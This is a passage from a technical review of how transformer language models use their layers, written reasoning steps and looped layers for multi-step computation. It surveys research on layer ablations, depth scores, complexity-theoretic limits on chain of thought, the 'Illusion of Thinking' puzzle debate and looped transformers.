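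*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to the way the problem is laid out. When the digits are arranged to suit the calculation, a different kind of model with only 321 parameters can represent a rule that works for numbers of any length. The paper's claim that transformers fail totally at multiplication is too strong, because Bai and colleagues had already disproved it for four-digit numbers. But the result supports the view that multiplication is hard for language models mainly because of how they encounter the problem in training, since a very small model can represent the calculation itself.

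## Do deeper models use their extra layers for longer reasoning?

The multiplication experiments showed that training does not always teach a model to use its spare layers. Large language models have dozens of layers, and one would expect them to use more of these on harder problems. If each hop needs the result of the one before, a four-hop question should use more layers than a two-hop question, with its last hop computed in the deepest of those layers.

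In 2025, Csordás and colleagues tested this expectation on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. Most of their measurements come from running the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems.

### What each layer contributes

Layer l adds aₗ + mₗ, the outputs of its two sublayers, to the residual stream. Its relative contribution compares the length of this addition with the length of the stream:

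‖aₗ + mₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖

In Llama 3.1 70B, the ratio was steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. The drop alone is weak evidence that the later layers do little. The norm of the residual stream grows as layers add to it, so a later layer needs a larger output to have the same relative effect.

The direction of the addition also changes near the middle. An output that points against the stream removes information, one that points the same way strengthens what is already there, and one at right angles adds something new. Layers in the first half mostly removed information, and those in the second half mostly strengthened what was already there.

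To test whether layers build on each other, the researchers skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the output of every later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model often changed the later layers' outputs a lot. Skipping a layer in the second half changed later layers' outputs little, but it changed the model's predictions about as much as skipping an early layer did. The late layers therefore affect the answer, but they work largely independently of one another.

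A variant of this test isolates the effect on future tokens. The researchers skip a layer only at positions up to some point in the text and measure changes only at the positions after it. If a late layer computed an intermediate result that the model needed further on, skipping that layer should change those later positions. But skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on them, apart from a few layers at the very top. The logit lens also showed the readout starting to approach the final prediction around the middle of the model. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the immediate next token.

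Qwen 3 32B was an exception. It used all its layers and began to combine information across tokens only around layer 40.

### Do harder problems go deeper?

Residual erasure shows up to which layer a model needs the information at a given token. Researchers replace that token's vector at one layer with an average vector from many other texts and check whether the answer changes. In the arithmetic example that Csordás and colleagues examined, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the model and then lost their importance together. If the model had calculated one step after another across its layers, the numbers for the last step should have mattered until deeper layers than the numbers for the first. The result for a two-hop question was less clear, but again the second half of the model hardly used the question's tokens.

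For a more systematic test, they defined a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by importance:

d = Σ l · eₗ / Σ eₗ

Here eₗ is the effect of skipping layer l on later layers at future tokens. A hypothetical four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1 has a depth score of 2, while one with effects of 1, 2, 3 and 4 has a score of 3. Csordás and colleagues calculated the score for competition problems at each difficulty level of the MATH dataset and for questions with different numbers of hops from the MQuAKE dataset, using 20 examples for each level. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of hops.

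They also tested whether a deeper model computes anything that a shallower one does not. They compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's hidden state from the smaller model's. If the larger model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, some of its states should have no good match in the smaller one. They found that layers at the same relative depth matched best, such as the middle layers of both models. The larger model seems to do much the same computation as the smaller one in more, smaller steps. This test covered only one pair of models, and even the best match leaves some error, which could include computation that the smaller model lacks.

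*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) repeated many of these measurements on Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. One of its measures is the layer at which the additions switch from removing information to strengthening it. The paper compared HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday description, with GSM8K and AIME24, a set of high-school competition problems.

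| Base model | Layers | Switch on HellaSwag | On GSM8K | On AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B (maths version) | 28 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 7B (maths version) | 28 | 16 | 11 | 16 |
| 14B | 48 | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| 32B | 64 | 43 | 46 | 46 |

The switch comes at a similar relative depth in small and large models, so the number of refining layers grows with the total. In the two larger models, it comes three layers later for mathematics than for everyday text, but no later for competition problems than for grade-school ones. Versions of these models trained to write long chains of reasoning did not use more of their depth.

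Such measures are rough. Two others, based on the logit lens, place the switch in the 32B model between layers 57 and 61, and one of them placed it at layer 1 for a small model on GSM8K. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are somewhat unstable.

### Removing and swapping layers

Earlier experiments had suggested that models can do without many of their layers. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The altered models kept 72–95% of their accuracy at predicting the next token, and swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Swapping did severe damage only at the ends of the stack, above all at the first layer, which Lad and colleagues regard as an extension of the embedding. This suggests that not every layer depends on the exact output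 of the one before.

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed the block of layers whose output differed least from its input, then repaired the damage with a little further training. Llama 2 70B could lose 40% or more of its layers with little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, before its accuracy dropped suddenly to chance. Qwen models reached that point after losing about 20%. On GSM8K, however, removing any layers lowered accuracy. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the shallow layers hold most of the knowledge, while deeper ones are important for higher-level computations such as mathematical reasoning.

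That division is too simple, because scores on HellaSwag, which is not a mathematics test, also fell after any removal. Results also depend on how a test is scored. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same MMLU questions in different ways. When they only compared the probabilities the model gave the listed answers, just the first few layers seemed essential. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle or deep layers also lowered scores sharply. On GSM8K, removing a single layer could lower Qwen3-8B's score by more than 50 percentage points.

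Longer written reasoning seems to be more easily disrupted by removing layers. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU declined gradually as they removed layers, while its score on AIME24 was near zero once they had removed a tenth of them. With two or three layers missing, the model no longer benefited from writing longer solutions, and fine-tuning on 10,000 worked examples did not restore this benefit. The models with layers removed often got stuck in loops. For example, one found the correct prime number, 17, and then kept repeating that 17 divides a certain number.

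These results show that reasoning tasks need the deeper layers, but not that those layers carry out the later steps of a problem. A late layer that only refines the next-token prediction could still be vital for long solutions, because small errors add up. Suppose removing a layer raises the chance of an error that ruins the solution from 1 in 10,000 per token to 1 in 1,000. The chance of writing 1,000 tokens without such an error then falls from 90% to 37%, but a one-token answer to a multiple-choice question is barely affected. Song and colleagues traced much of one large drop to a few attention heads, which they call reasoning heads, in the final layer of Qwen3-8B. No later layer in the same pass can use what those heads produce, so they may only help the model write the right token.

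The harm seems to come from losing whole layers, not just from having fewer weights. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that removing individual weights inside the layers mostly left written reasoning as good as before and sometimes improved it.

### Where depth clearly helps

The strongest evidence that models can use depth for longer reasoning comes from a controlled study of school mathematics. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) generated word problems about quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom of a school. They put the sentences in random order and used arithmetic modulo 23 to keep the numbers small. They trained models from scratch on these problems alone, to be sure that the test problems had not leaked into the training data. On the harder version of the dataset,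 the models trained on solutions of up to 21 operations and were tested on solutions of up to 32.

They varied the number of layers at two model sizes, making the models narrower as they got deeper so that the total number of weights stayed about the same. The larger size had about twice as many weights. These are the average accuracies over all their tests:

| Layers | Smaller size | Larger size |
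|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.2% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 90.3% | 91.3% |
| 12 | 91.9% | 92.1% |
| 16 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 94.0% | 94.7% |

Most of the gain comes between four and eight layers, but the differences are larger on the hardest problems. On problems with 32 operations and the question at the end, the larger four-layer model solved 27%, while the smaller 20-layer model solved 87%.

Depth matters here even though the models wrote out their solutions step by step, because the solutions in the training data include only the quantities needed for the answer. Before writing the first step, a model has to work out which quantities those are by tracing the dependencies back from the question. Ye and colleagues used probes to test whether each layer's hidden states held this information. Early layers identified needed quantities one or two links from the question, and later layers identified more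 distant ones. This fits the natural expectation that deeper models use their extra layers for longer reasoning, at least in small models with a single kind of task. Ye and colleagues add that models would need less depth if the training solutions included the planning, and that a single layer might trace more than one link.

Depth also predicts performance across existing models. Csordás and colleagues regressed the scores of 132 open base models on depth and the widths of the residual stream and feed-forward sublayers. Depth was highly significant (p < 0.0001), even when they allowed for differences between model families. However, the regression did not include the amount or quality of training data, and developers may train their deepest models on more and better data.

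*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) proposes that extra layers help by averaging out errors, which would improve performance without longer chains of reasoning. The researchers fitted a formula for loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, to about 200 data points from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind had trained to study the effects of scale. The formula splits the loss into parts that depend on width, depth and training data. The part that depends on depth ℓ shrinks roughly as 1/ℓ, so doubling the number of layers about halves that part.

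Under the averaging explanation, ℓ layers all estimate the same overall change to the hidden state, and each supplies a share of it with an error proportional to 1/ℓ. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of the number of layers. The total error is therefore proportional to √ℓ × 1/ℓ = 1/√ℓ. The loss near its minimum grows with the square of the error, so the added loss is proportional to 1/ℓ.

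The hidden states fit this account. In Pythia-410m, a small open model, nearly all tokens received similar small updates from layer to layer in the middle of the stack. Deeper Pythia models made smaller updates per layer, and neighbouring updates had little in common. If the layers instead followed one smooth path in ever finer steps, neighbouring updates should be similar, and the loss in a fully trained model should fall much faster with depth, as 1/ℓ³. Liu and colleagues cannot exclude other mechanisms that would produce the same figures. They also allow for limited composition, in which groups of layers perform different functions and averaging happens within each group.

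Averaging can explain why deeper models perform better even though many of their layers look interchangeable. This explanation is less informative about reasoning, because the loss is measured over every token of ordinary text. Mathematics is only a tiny fraction of that text, so a benefit of depth for mathematics might not show up in the overall loss, as Ye and colleagues point out.

### Why the measurements disagree

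The depth score did not rise with problem difficulty, but in Claude Opus 4.5 the intermediate results of a short calculation appeared at successive layers, and interventions confirmed the order. One difference is that the calculation had to be complete by the next token, whereas the solutions in GSM8K and MATH spell out their steps. A harder problem in those datasets may therefore need a longer solution without much more work per token.

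The depth score also misses steps that the model carries out at the last position, just before answering, because it counts only what a layer contributes to future tokens. And a harder problem may need only slightly more depth. With the doubling method for lookups, going from two hops to four takes one extra layer, which would be hard to detect in an average over 20 examples from an 80-layer model.

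These points do not fully resolve the conflict, because the erasure test on arithmetic covered the answer itself and still showed no sign of successive steps in Llama. Opus 4.5 is newer and more capable, and may compose more steps in a single pass.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, avoided some of these problems by using questions with one-token answers. In a two-hop story, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model has to fill in "daughter" as Elizabeth's relation to Michael. The stories had 2 to 10 hops, with 100 test examples of each length. The pretrained models had up to 14 billion parameters.

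In most of the smaller models, the logit lens showed answers emerging at the same layer for short and long stories. In several of the larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B, answers emerged a few layers earlier for short stories. The researchers also changed one relation in a story and copied hidden states between the two versions, to see at which layers information about that relation moved to other tokens. In longer stories, it generally began to move earlier. So the models used more layers for longer chains partly by starting sooner. This would not raise a depth score and might lower it, because extra work in early layers lowers the average. Curth and colleagues call their evidence for pretrained models limited, and one pattern, the earlier arrival of information at the final token, disappeared in stories with more varied relations.

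Training makes a clearer difference. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, later steps of a calculation used deeper layers. The models used more of their depth when they were not also trained to predict the questions, whose wording and numbers are largely unpredictable. A variant that reuses its layers used even more of its depth. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model on the same kind of arithmetic changed little. The fixed pattern in Llama 3.1 therefore results from how that model was trained, and it does not show that a stack of layers cannot do more.

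Using more depth also has drawbacks. When Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on family stories, the models needed more layers for harder stories, as expected. But they lost their general language ability and did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops, which were longer than any in training. When the researchers trained only the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and handled the longer stories, although their answers emerged at about the same layer for every length. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully retrained models had learned to use all their layers on stories of the training lengths and had none left for longer ones.

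## What does writing out intermediate steps add?

A model can continue a computation past its last layer by writing out intermediate results. Each token it writes goes back to the first layer, so T written tokens allow up to T passes in sequence. Every later pass can start from a written result, unlike a filler dot, which carries no intermediate result.

### Keeping a running product

Multiplying a long list of permutations shows the difference clearly. Take the eight swaps of neighbouring places from the earlier example: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5, and then the same four again. A model could write down the arrangement after each swap:

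21345, 31245, 41235, 51234, 52134, 53124, 54123, 45123

In each entry, the nth digit is the current place of the object that began in place n. The last entry, 45123, matches the result of combining the swaps in pairs.

To write each entry, the model needs only the previous entry and the next permutation in the list. With five objects, there are 120 possibilities for each, so a table with 14,400 rows covers every case. The work per token does not grow with the list, so a fixed number of layers is enough for any length. For a million permutations, combining them in pairs in a single pass takes 85 layers by Merrill and Sabharwal's formula. Writing out the running product takes only a few layers, but the model has to write a million entries.

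### What a given number of steps can compute

Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main theorems on how the power of a transformer grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering. Some of these theorems assume averaging hard attention, in which a head attends only to the positions with the highest score, and equally to each, whereas real models use softmax. All the results in the table hold with logarithmic precision.

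| Written tokens, for an input of length n | What the model can compute | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | Only problems in TC0 | Softmax |
| Proportional to n | Only problems solvable in time proportional to n² | Averaging hard |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | Averaging hard |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer program can | Softmax |

A logarithmic number of tokens adds so little because a circuit can try every possible chain of thought at once. With a vocabulary of two tokens, for instance, there are only about a million chains of 20 tokens. For each chain, the circuit checks in parallel whether the model would have written each token given the ones before it. Each check is a single pass through the model, which a TC0 circuit can reproduce, and only the model's actual chain succeeds on every check.

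Extra layers add more power than the same number of written tokens. If the number of layers grows with log n, where n is the input length, a transformer can multiply any number of permutations. A transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes log n tokens cannot, unless TC0 equals NC1. An extra layer passes on a whole vector at every position, whereas a written token passes on only one choice from the vocabulary.

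The proofs for longer chains have the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that can run any algorithm. The machine has a head that moves along a tape of cells and reads and writes one symbol at a time. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes down the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. It keeps no copy of the tape. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer does three things:

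1. It adds up all past moves to get the head's position.
2. It finds the most recent step at which the head was in that position.
3. It reads off the symbol that the machine wrote there.

With polynomially many tokens, a transformer can solve every problem in P. It cannot solve problems outside P, because an ordinary computer can run the transformer in polynomial time.

With unlimited tokens, transformers are Turing-complete, meaning they can run any program. The proof in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-complete* (2026) needs only logarithmic precision, unlike the early proofs. The model itself must end the computation by writing a special token. Real models have a limited context window, so they cannot write indefinitely. Like the other results in the table, Turing completeness concerns expressivity, not learnability.

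### Taking the written steps away

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, published in September, study what a model can still do after it has lost its chain of thought. Their starting point is that running a transformer a constant number of times still amounts to a TC0 circuit, because a few circuits of constant depth in a row make another one. They call the best accuracy that such circuits can reach on a task its ceiling. Three theorems follow for every transformer, however it was trained:

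1. Necessity: if we replace the chain with something that does not depend on its content, such as filler or the question again, accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling.
2. Depth: no TC0 circuit can write chains similar to those of a model that beats the ceiling. If the model gets 90% right and the ceiling is 20%, there must be some set of chains that the model and its imitator produce with probabilities at least 70 percentage points apart.
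3. Locality: once the chain is complete, one more pass is enough to get the answer from it. Any sequential work beyond that pass must have happened in the chain.

For the 60 even permutations of five objects, He and colleagues say accuracy can be no better than chance, 1 in 60, citing 2013 work by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola. This limit must depend on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, since an unconditional proof of the limit would also prove the conjecture.

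To test the theory, the researchers trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, to multiply between 8 and 128 of these permutations. Models that wrote out the running product were right at every length. When the written steps were replaced with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer also needed the steps. On lists of 32 permutations, they got 71–80% right with the steps and stayed at chance without them.

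This drop alone does not show that the task required written steps. Accuracy also fell to chance on a control task that amounts to adding numbers modulo 60, which a single pass can do by counting. A model trained to rely on written steps may never have learned to solve the problems without them.

Models that He and colleagues trained without written steps give better evidence. During training, the models received the correct running product at every position, so they did not lack a training signal. They solved the addition task completely. On permutations, two-layer models tracked only about the first 8 in a longer list, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110.

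In another test, the models wrote down every k-th running product, and accuracy stayed at chance unless k was 1. He and colleagues take this as evidence that the chain must grow with the input. But a chain with every second product also grows with the input, and a four-layer model that can track 30 permutations in one pass should be able to multiply two, so training probably failed to find that solution.

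### Why shuffled sentences do little harm

He and colleagues also tested four open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on two collections of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. They let each model finish its chain of reasoning, then replaced the chain and made the model answer immediately. When they replaced it with filler, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. On AIME, the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-32B, fell by 82 points on the 2024 problems and 69 points on the 2025 problems.

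We don't know the most a model could solve on these problems without written steps, so the drops in accuracy measure how much these particular models depend on them. Without written steps, the four models solved 13–33% of MATH-500, and the largest solved the most. GPT-6 Astra's much higher score on other competition problems suggests that newer models can do much of this work in one pass.

Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain of reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain, although 33–45% of the shuffled chains still contained the correct answer.

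The model has already worked through the problem before the researchers shuffle anything, and one of its sentences usually states the answer. In the final pass, it only has to find that sentence, wherever it is. Shuffling the tokens, however, separates the answer from words such as "so the total is", leaving nothing to mark which number is right. He and colleagues argue that restoring the order would take sequential work that one pass cannot do. A simpler explanation is that shuffling the tokens destroys much of the information about which number is the answer, so even a much deeper model would struggle.

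Results from cutting the chain short support this view of the final pass. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B got 13%, 33% and 60% right when given only the first quarter, half and three quarters of its chain. The kept part already contained the answer in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases. The shuffling test does not examine the stage when the model is writing the chain, where sentence order still matters because later sentences build on earlier ones.

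### From possible steps to learned steps

Large models can do badly at the task that four-layer transformers learned perfectly. He et al. described an object with 60 possible orientations to Qwen3-32B, gave it a list of rotations and explained the effect of each. With its full chain of thought, the model named the correct final orientation in 62% of cases after four rotations and 29% after eight. Written steps make the solution possible, but a model also has to learn which steps to write and how to use them, ideally in a way that still works on longer problems.

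In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) examine whether models can learn to write chains that stay correct beyond the lengths seen in training. They use an idealised account of learning in which a model generalises to longer inputs if a C-RASP program, which works by counting and comparing, can produce the whole chain. They prove that with a fixed vocabulary and standard positional encodings, such programs solve only problems in TC0. For a problem outside TC0, their account predicts that a model trained on chains of limited length will fail on sufficiently longer ones. Writing out steps would then greatly expand what a transformer can express without extending guaranteed generalisation beyond TC0.

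To simulate a Turing machine, the model has to copy arbitrary strings and find the most recent entry among many similar ones, and both operations cause trouble. As the chain grows, attention has to distinguish the latest entry from more and more older ones.

Kraus and colleagues also found a way around both problems. They give each tape cell its own label, called a signpost token, so the model can refer to the cell directly. They also record only changes of value. For example, if a lamp is initially off and the chain records each change as "off to on" or "on to off", the lamp is on when there is one more "off to on" entry than "on to off" entries. The model can therefore count entries instead of looking for the latest one. If the supply of labels grows with the problem, transformers can then learn to simulate any Turing machine at every length, again under the idealised account of learning.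 The chain's length is proportional to the machine's running time plus the length of the input.

The method also helped in practice when Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer models on inputs of up to 30 items and tested them on up to 60. When the task was to decide whether a string had an even number of ones, models that recorded changes were reliable at twice the training length, while those using an ordinary chain failed. For permutations of five objects, signposts alone worked up to 1.7 times the training length, and adding change records improved results further. Three existing language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, also did better on long problems when their prompts used numbers as signposts. A real model can read only a limited amount of text, so it needs only a limited set of labels.

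The negative half of this result is easy to overstate. In *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, Wei (2026) uses it to argue that a pure transformer cannot learn structural generalisation, defined as applying a finite set of rules correctly to expressions nested to any depth. Evaluating nested formulas with "and", "or" and "not" is as hard as any problem in NC1, so the theorem applies if TC0 and NC1 differ. But Wei leaves out the second theorem, in which labels remove the barrier. People also do not meet Wei's standard in practice, and Wei acknowledges that they struggle with three levels of centre embedding, as in "the rat the cat the dog chased bit died".

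*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent learns to track permutations by writing down the state after each move. The model can handle much longer lists of moves than it saw in training if exactly one move leads from any given state to any other, as when the state is the full arrangement of five people in five seats. If the model records only where one person sits, 24 different permutations take that person from seat 1 to seat 3. This ambiguity spreads attention over irrelevant entries, and the model generalises only to a constant multiple of the training length.

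Even in the harder case, the model can learn to solve longer problems by training on its own chains. Each round roughly doubles the length it can solve, up to the maximum length in the theory. Huang and colleagues confirmed the pattern in experiments, using a cycle of six states for the easy case and permutations of five objects for the hard one. Their proof relies on distinct names for the steps, which play a similar role to Kraus and colleagues' signposts.

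### How far ahead models plan

If a model had already worked out the whole solution before it began to write, the written steps would only report it. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such planning by training a small network to predict, from the model's hidden state at each token, what it would write next, how long its reasoning would be and what its final answer would be. They tested Qwen3-32B on twelve tasks, along with a smaller model they had trained on those tasks.

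In one task, the model had to decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. After the model had counted all but the last digit, the probe for the smaller model did no better than chance, at 51%, even though the whole sequence had been in the prompt from the start. After the last digit, the probe reached 97%. On a task about following links in a network, the answer also became readable only when the path was complete.

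On general-knowledge questions, by contrast, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the reasoning, although less accurately than the model could answer directly. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a vague impression of the answer rather than a planned solution. When they used the probe to skip written reasoning wherever it was confident, Qwen3-32B skipped the reasoning on 16% of common-sense questions and on none of the counting problems. Average accuracy over all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

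A probe can miss a plan it was not trained to detect, and the rhyme experiment showed that models plan some words in advance. But planning the end of a line is much easier than solving a long problem in advance. For tasks that need many exact steps, the evidence suggests that models mostly work out the steps as they write.

### The Illusion of Thinking

By 2025, developers had trained models to write long chains of thought before answering, and these so-called reasoning models did much better on mathematics and programming. In June of that year, a group at Apple published an influential critique, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini on four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust:

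- In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves n disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping involves swapping n red and n blue pieces along a line with one free space, in (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own is present.
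- Blocks World asks for a rearrangement of stacked blocks.

On easy puzzles, models without written reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. On moderately hard ones, written reasoning helped. Beyond some level of difficulty, both kinds of model failed completely. DeepSeek-R1 solved the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks in 18% of attempts and never solved it with nine. As puzzles approached the level where the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution algorithm hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be facing fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

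Lawsen (2025) replied within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the results mostly reflected test design. At about ten tokens per move, a complete Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 disks needs about 82,000 tokens, but Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write at most 64,000. Some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid an overly long answer. The River Crossing tests also included unsolvable cases, with six or more pairs and a boat for three. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, although there were few trials.

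The criticism of River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases in a revised version, along with Towers of more than 12 disks. The output limit explains less of the failures, since by Lawsen's own estimate a solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and the models typically made their first mistake around move 40 of 255. In River Crossing, the models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

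Shojaee and colleagues rejected the use of programs because they wanted to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself, which is a reasonable aim, just as a mathematics exam may forbid software. But a model that writes a correct program for any number of disks has a general description of the solution, so if it can't list hundreds of moves, the failure is in execution. The puzzle results are therefore better evidence about how reliably these models carry out long procedures than about whether they understand those procedures.

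*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without end. In River Crossing, however, the model solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take about 200 moves. These cases can be solved by repeating a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. The hardest cases had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

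### Later attempts without tools

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave several later models the solution strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and tested them without tools. The models usually did best when every move was a separate request that contained only the current position. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had already solved much larger Towers of Hanoi with a similar method that took a vote among several answers for each move.

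Voting works there because errors are rare and spread evenly over the moves. In Checker Jumping, models almost always get most moves right, but they get a few wrong more than half the time, and on those moves voting favours the wrong answer. The difficult moves are largely different for different models, so the difficulty does not seem to come from the puzzle itself.

Pushkin and Abbé have the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagree, which can expose a bad move through its consequences. With this method, o4-mini solved Checker Jumping with 13 pieces of each colour, which takes 195 moves, in 76% of attempts. GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort, solved it with 17 of each colour, which takes 323 moves, in 80%. In Apple's tests, the accuracy of earlier models had collapsed with four of each colour. Outside software kept track of the position between requests, but the language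 models worked out every move, so the earlier collapse is unlikely to have marked a fixed limit of written reasoning.

### Long state tracking, with and without a solver

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that the architecture does impose a limit. In their main task, a model must find a series of swaps between neighbours that puts a row of 8, 12 or 16 objects into a target order. They tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. On problems that need more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17–42% with written reasoning alone and 76–94% with access to an exact solver. The remaining failures with the solver came from formatting and copying mistakes.

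They call the number of swaps at which unaided accuracy falls to 50% the deterministic horizon, and it was between 19 and 31 for the twelve models. Their explanation is that the chance of a mistake at each step grows as the chain gets longer, because attention spreads over more and more text. For GPT-4o, they fit an error rate of 2% plus 0.1% for each step already taken. The chance of m steps without a mistake is then at most

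exp(−0.02m − 0.001 · m(m + 1)/2)

This gives an accuracy of 77% for 10 steps, 50% for 22 and 34% for 30, close to the measured values. The fit uses the same data, so the match is not an independent test. At 95% reliability, the horizon is only about two steps.

The evidence that this limit is architectural is weaker. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 correct solutions and gained only 0.9 percentage points, but they acknowledge that testing one model with 5,000 examples cannot distinguish a capacity limit from a lack of data. They calculate that attention's total capacity far exceeds what the task requires. The measured spread of attention accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors that their model requires.

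The four-layer transformers trained by He and colleagues tracked 128 permutations without a mistake, which makes them a strong counterexample to a general limit of this kind. Their task was easier, with five objects and the moves already given. But Guo and colleagues' task doesn't require much searching either, because repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order always leads to the target. At these lengths, training on the right kind of written steps seems to matter more than the architecture. For models without such training, a solver is more reliable, and it did better than written reasoning at every depth Guo and colleagues measured.

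## What does running the same layers repeatedly add?

A looped transformer can compute for longer without generating extra tokens. It passes its hidden state through the same layers several times before it outputs the next token. Researchers also call this design recurrent depth.

### How a loop works

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, trained a looped model with 28 stored layers. Eight entry layers process the embeddings. A block of 12 layers then runs eight times, each time on its own previous output, and eight exit layers turn the result into a prediction. If P stands for the entry layers, F for the shared block, G for the exit layers and R for the number of runs, the model computes:

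h₀ = P(x)

hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ), for r = 0 to R − 1

output = G(h_R)

The effective depth is the number of layers that run one after another for a single token, here 8 + 12 × 8 + 8 = 112. An ordinary transformer of the same depth has to store four times as many layers. An ordinary 28-layer model can also run 112 layers in sequence by generating three tokens before its answer, since that takes four passes.

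| Model | Layers stored | Layers in sequence | What passes from one round to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 28 layers | 28 | 28 | There is only one round |
| Looped | 28 | 112 | The hidden state at every position |
| Ordinary, 112 layers | 112 | 112 | The hidden state at every position |
| Ordinary, 28 layers, with three written tokens | 28 | 112 | One token |

Looping reduces the memory needed for weights but not the computation, which is about the same per token as in the 112-layer stack. The looped model also has to store as many keys and values for earlier tokens, because every run of the block produces new ones.

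Writing out steps can take much less computation than looping when the prompt is long and the chain of steps is short. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the looped model runs 112 layers at each position, or 112,000 layer runs. The ordinary 28-layer model does 28,000, plus 84 for three written tokens. But a hard problem may take thousands of written tokens, which the model has to produce one at a time.

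A loop can carry far more information from one round to the next than a written token can. The hidden state in this model has 1,536 numbers per position, which at 16 bits each could hold up to 24,576 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. The model surely cannot use all of the hidden state's capacity, and written tokens have other advantages. People can read them, and writing one replaces an approximate internal value with an exact symbol, so small errors do not build up from one step to the next.

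### From the Universal Transformer to Ouro

Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 with the Universal Transformer, which applied a single layer repeatedly and had a mechanism that determined when to stop. Soon afterwards, ALBERT used shared layers mainly to make the model smaller. Looping then received little attention until 2025, when two groups tried it in language models with billions of parameters.

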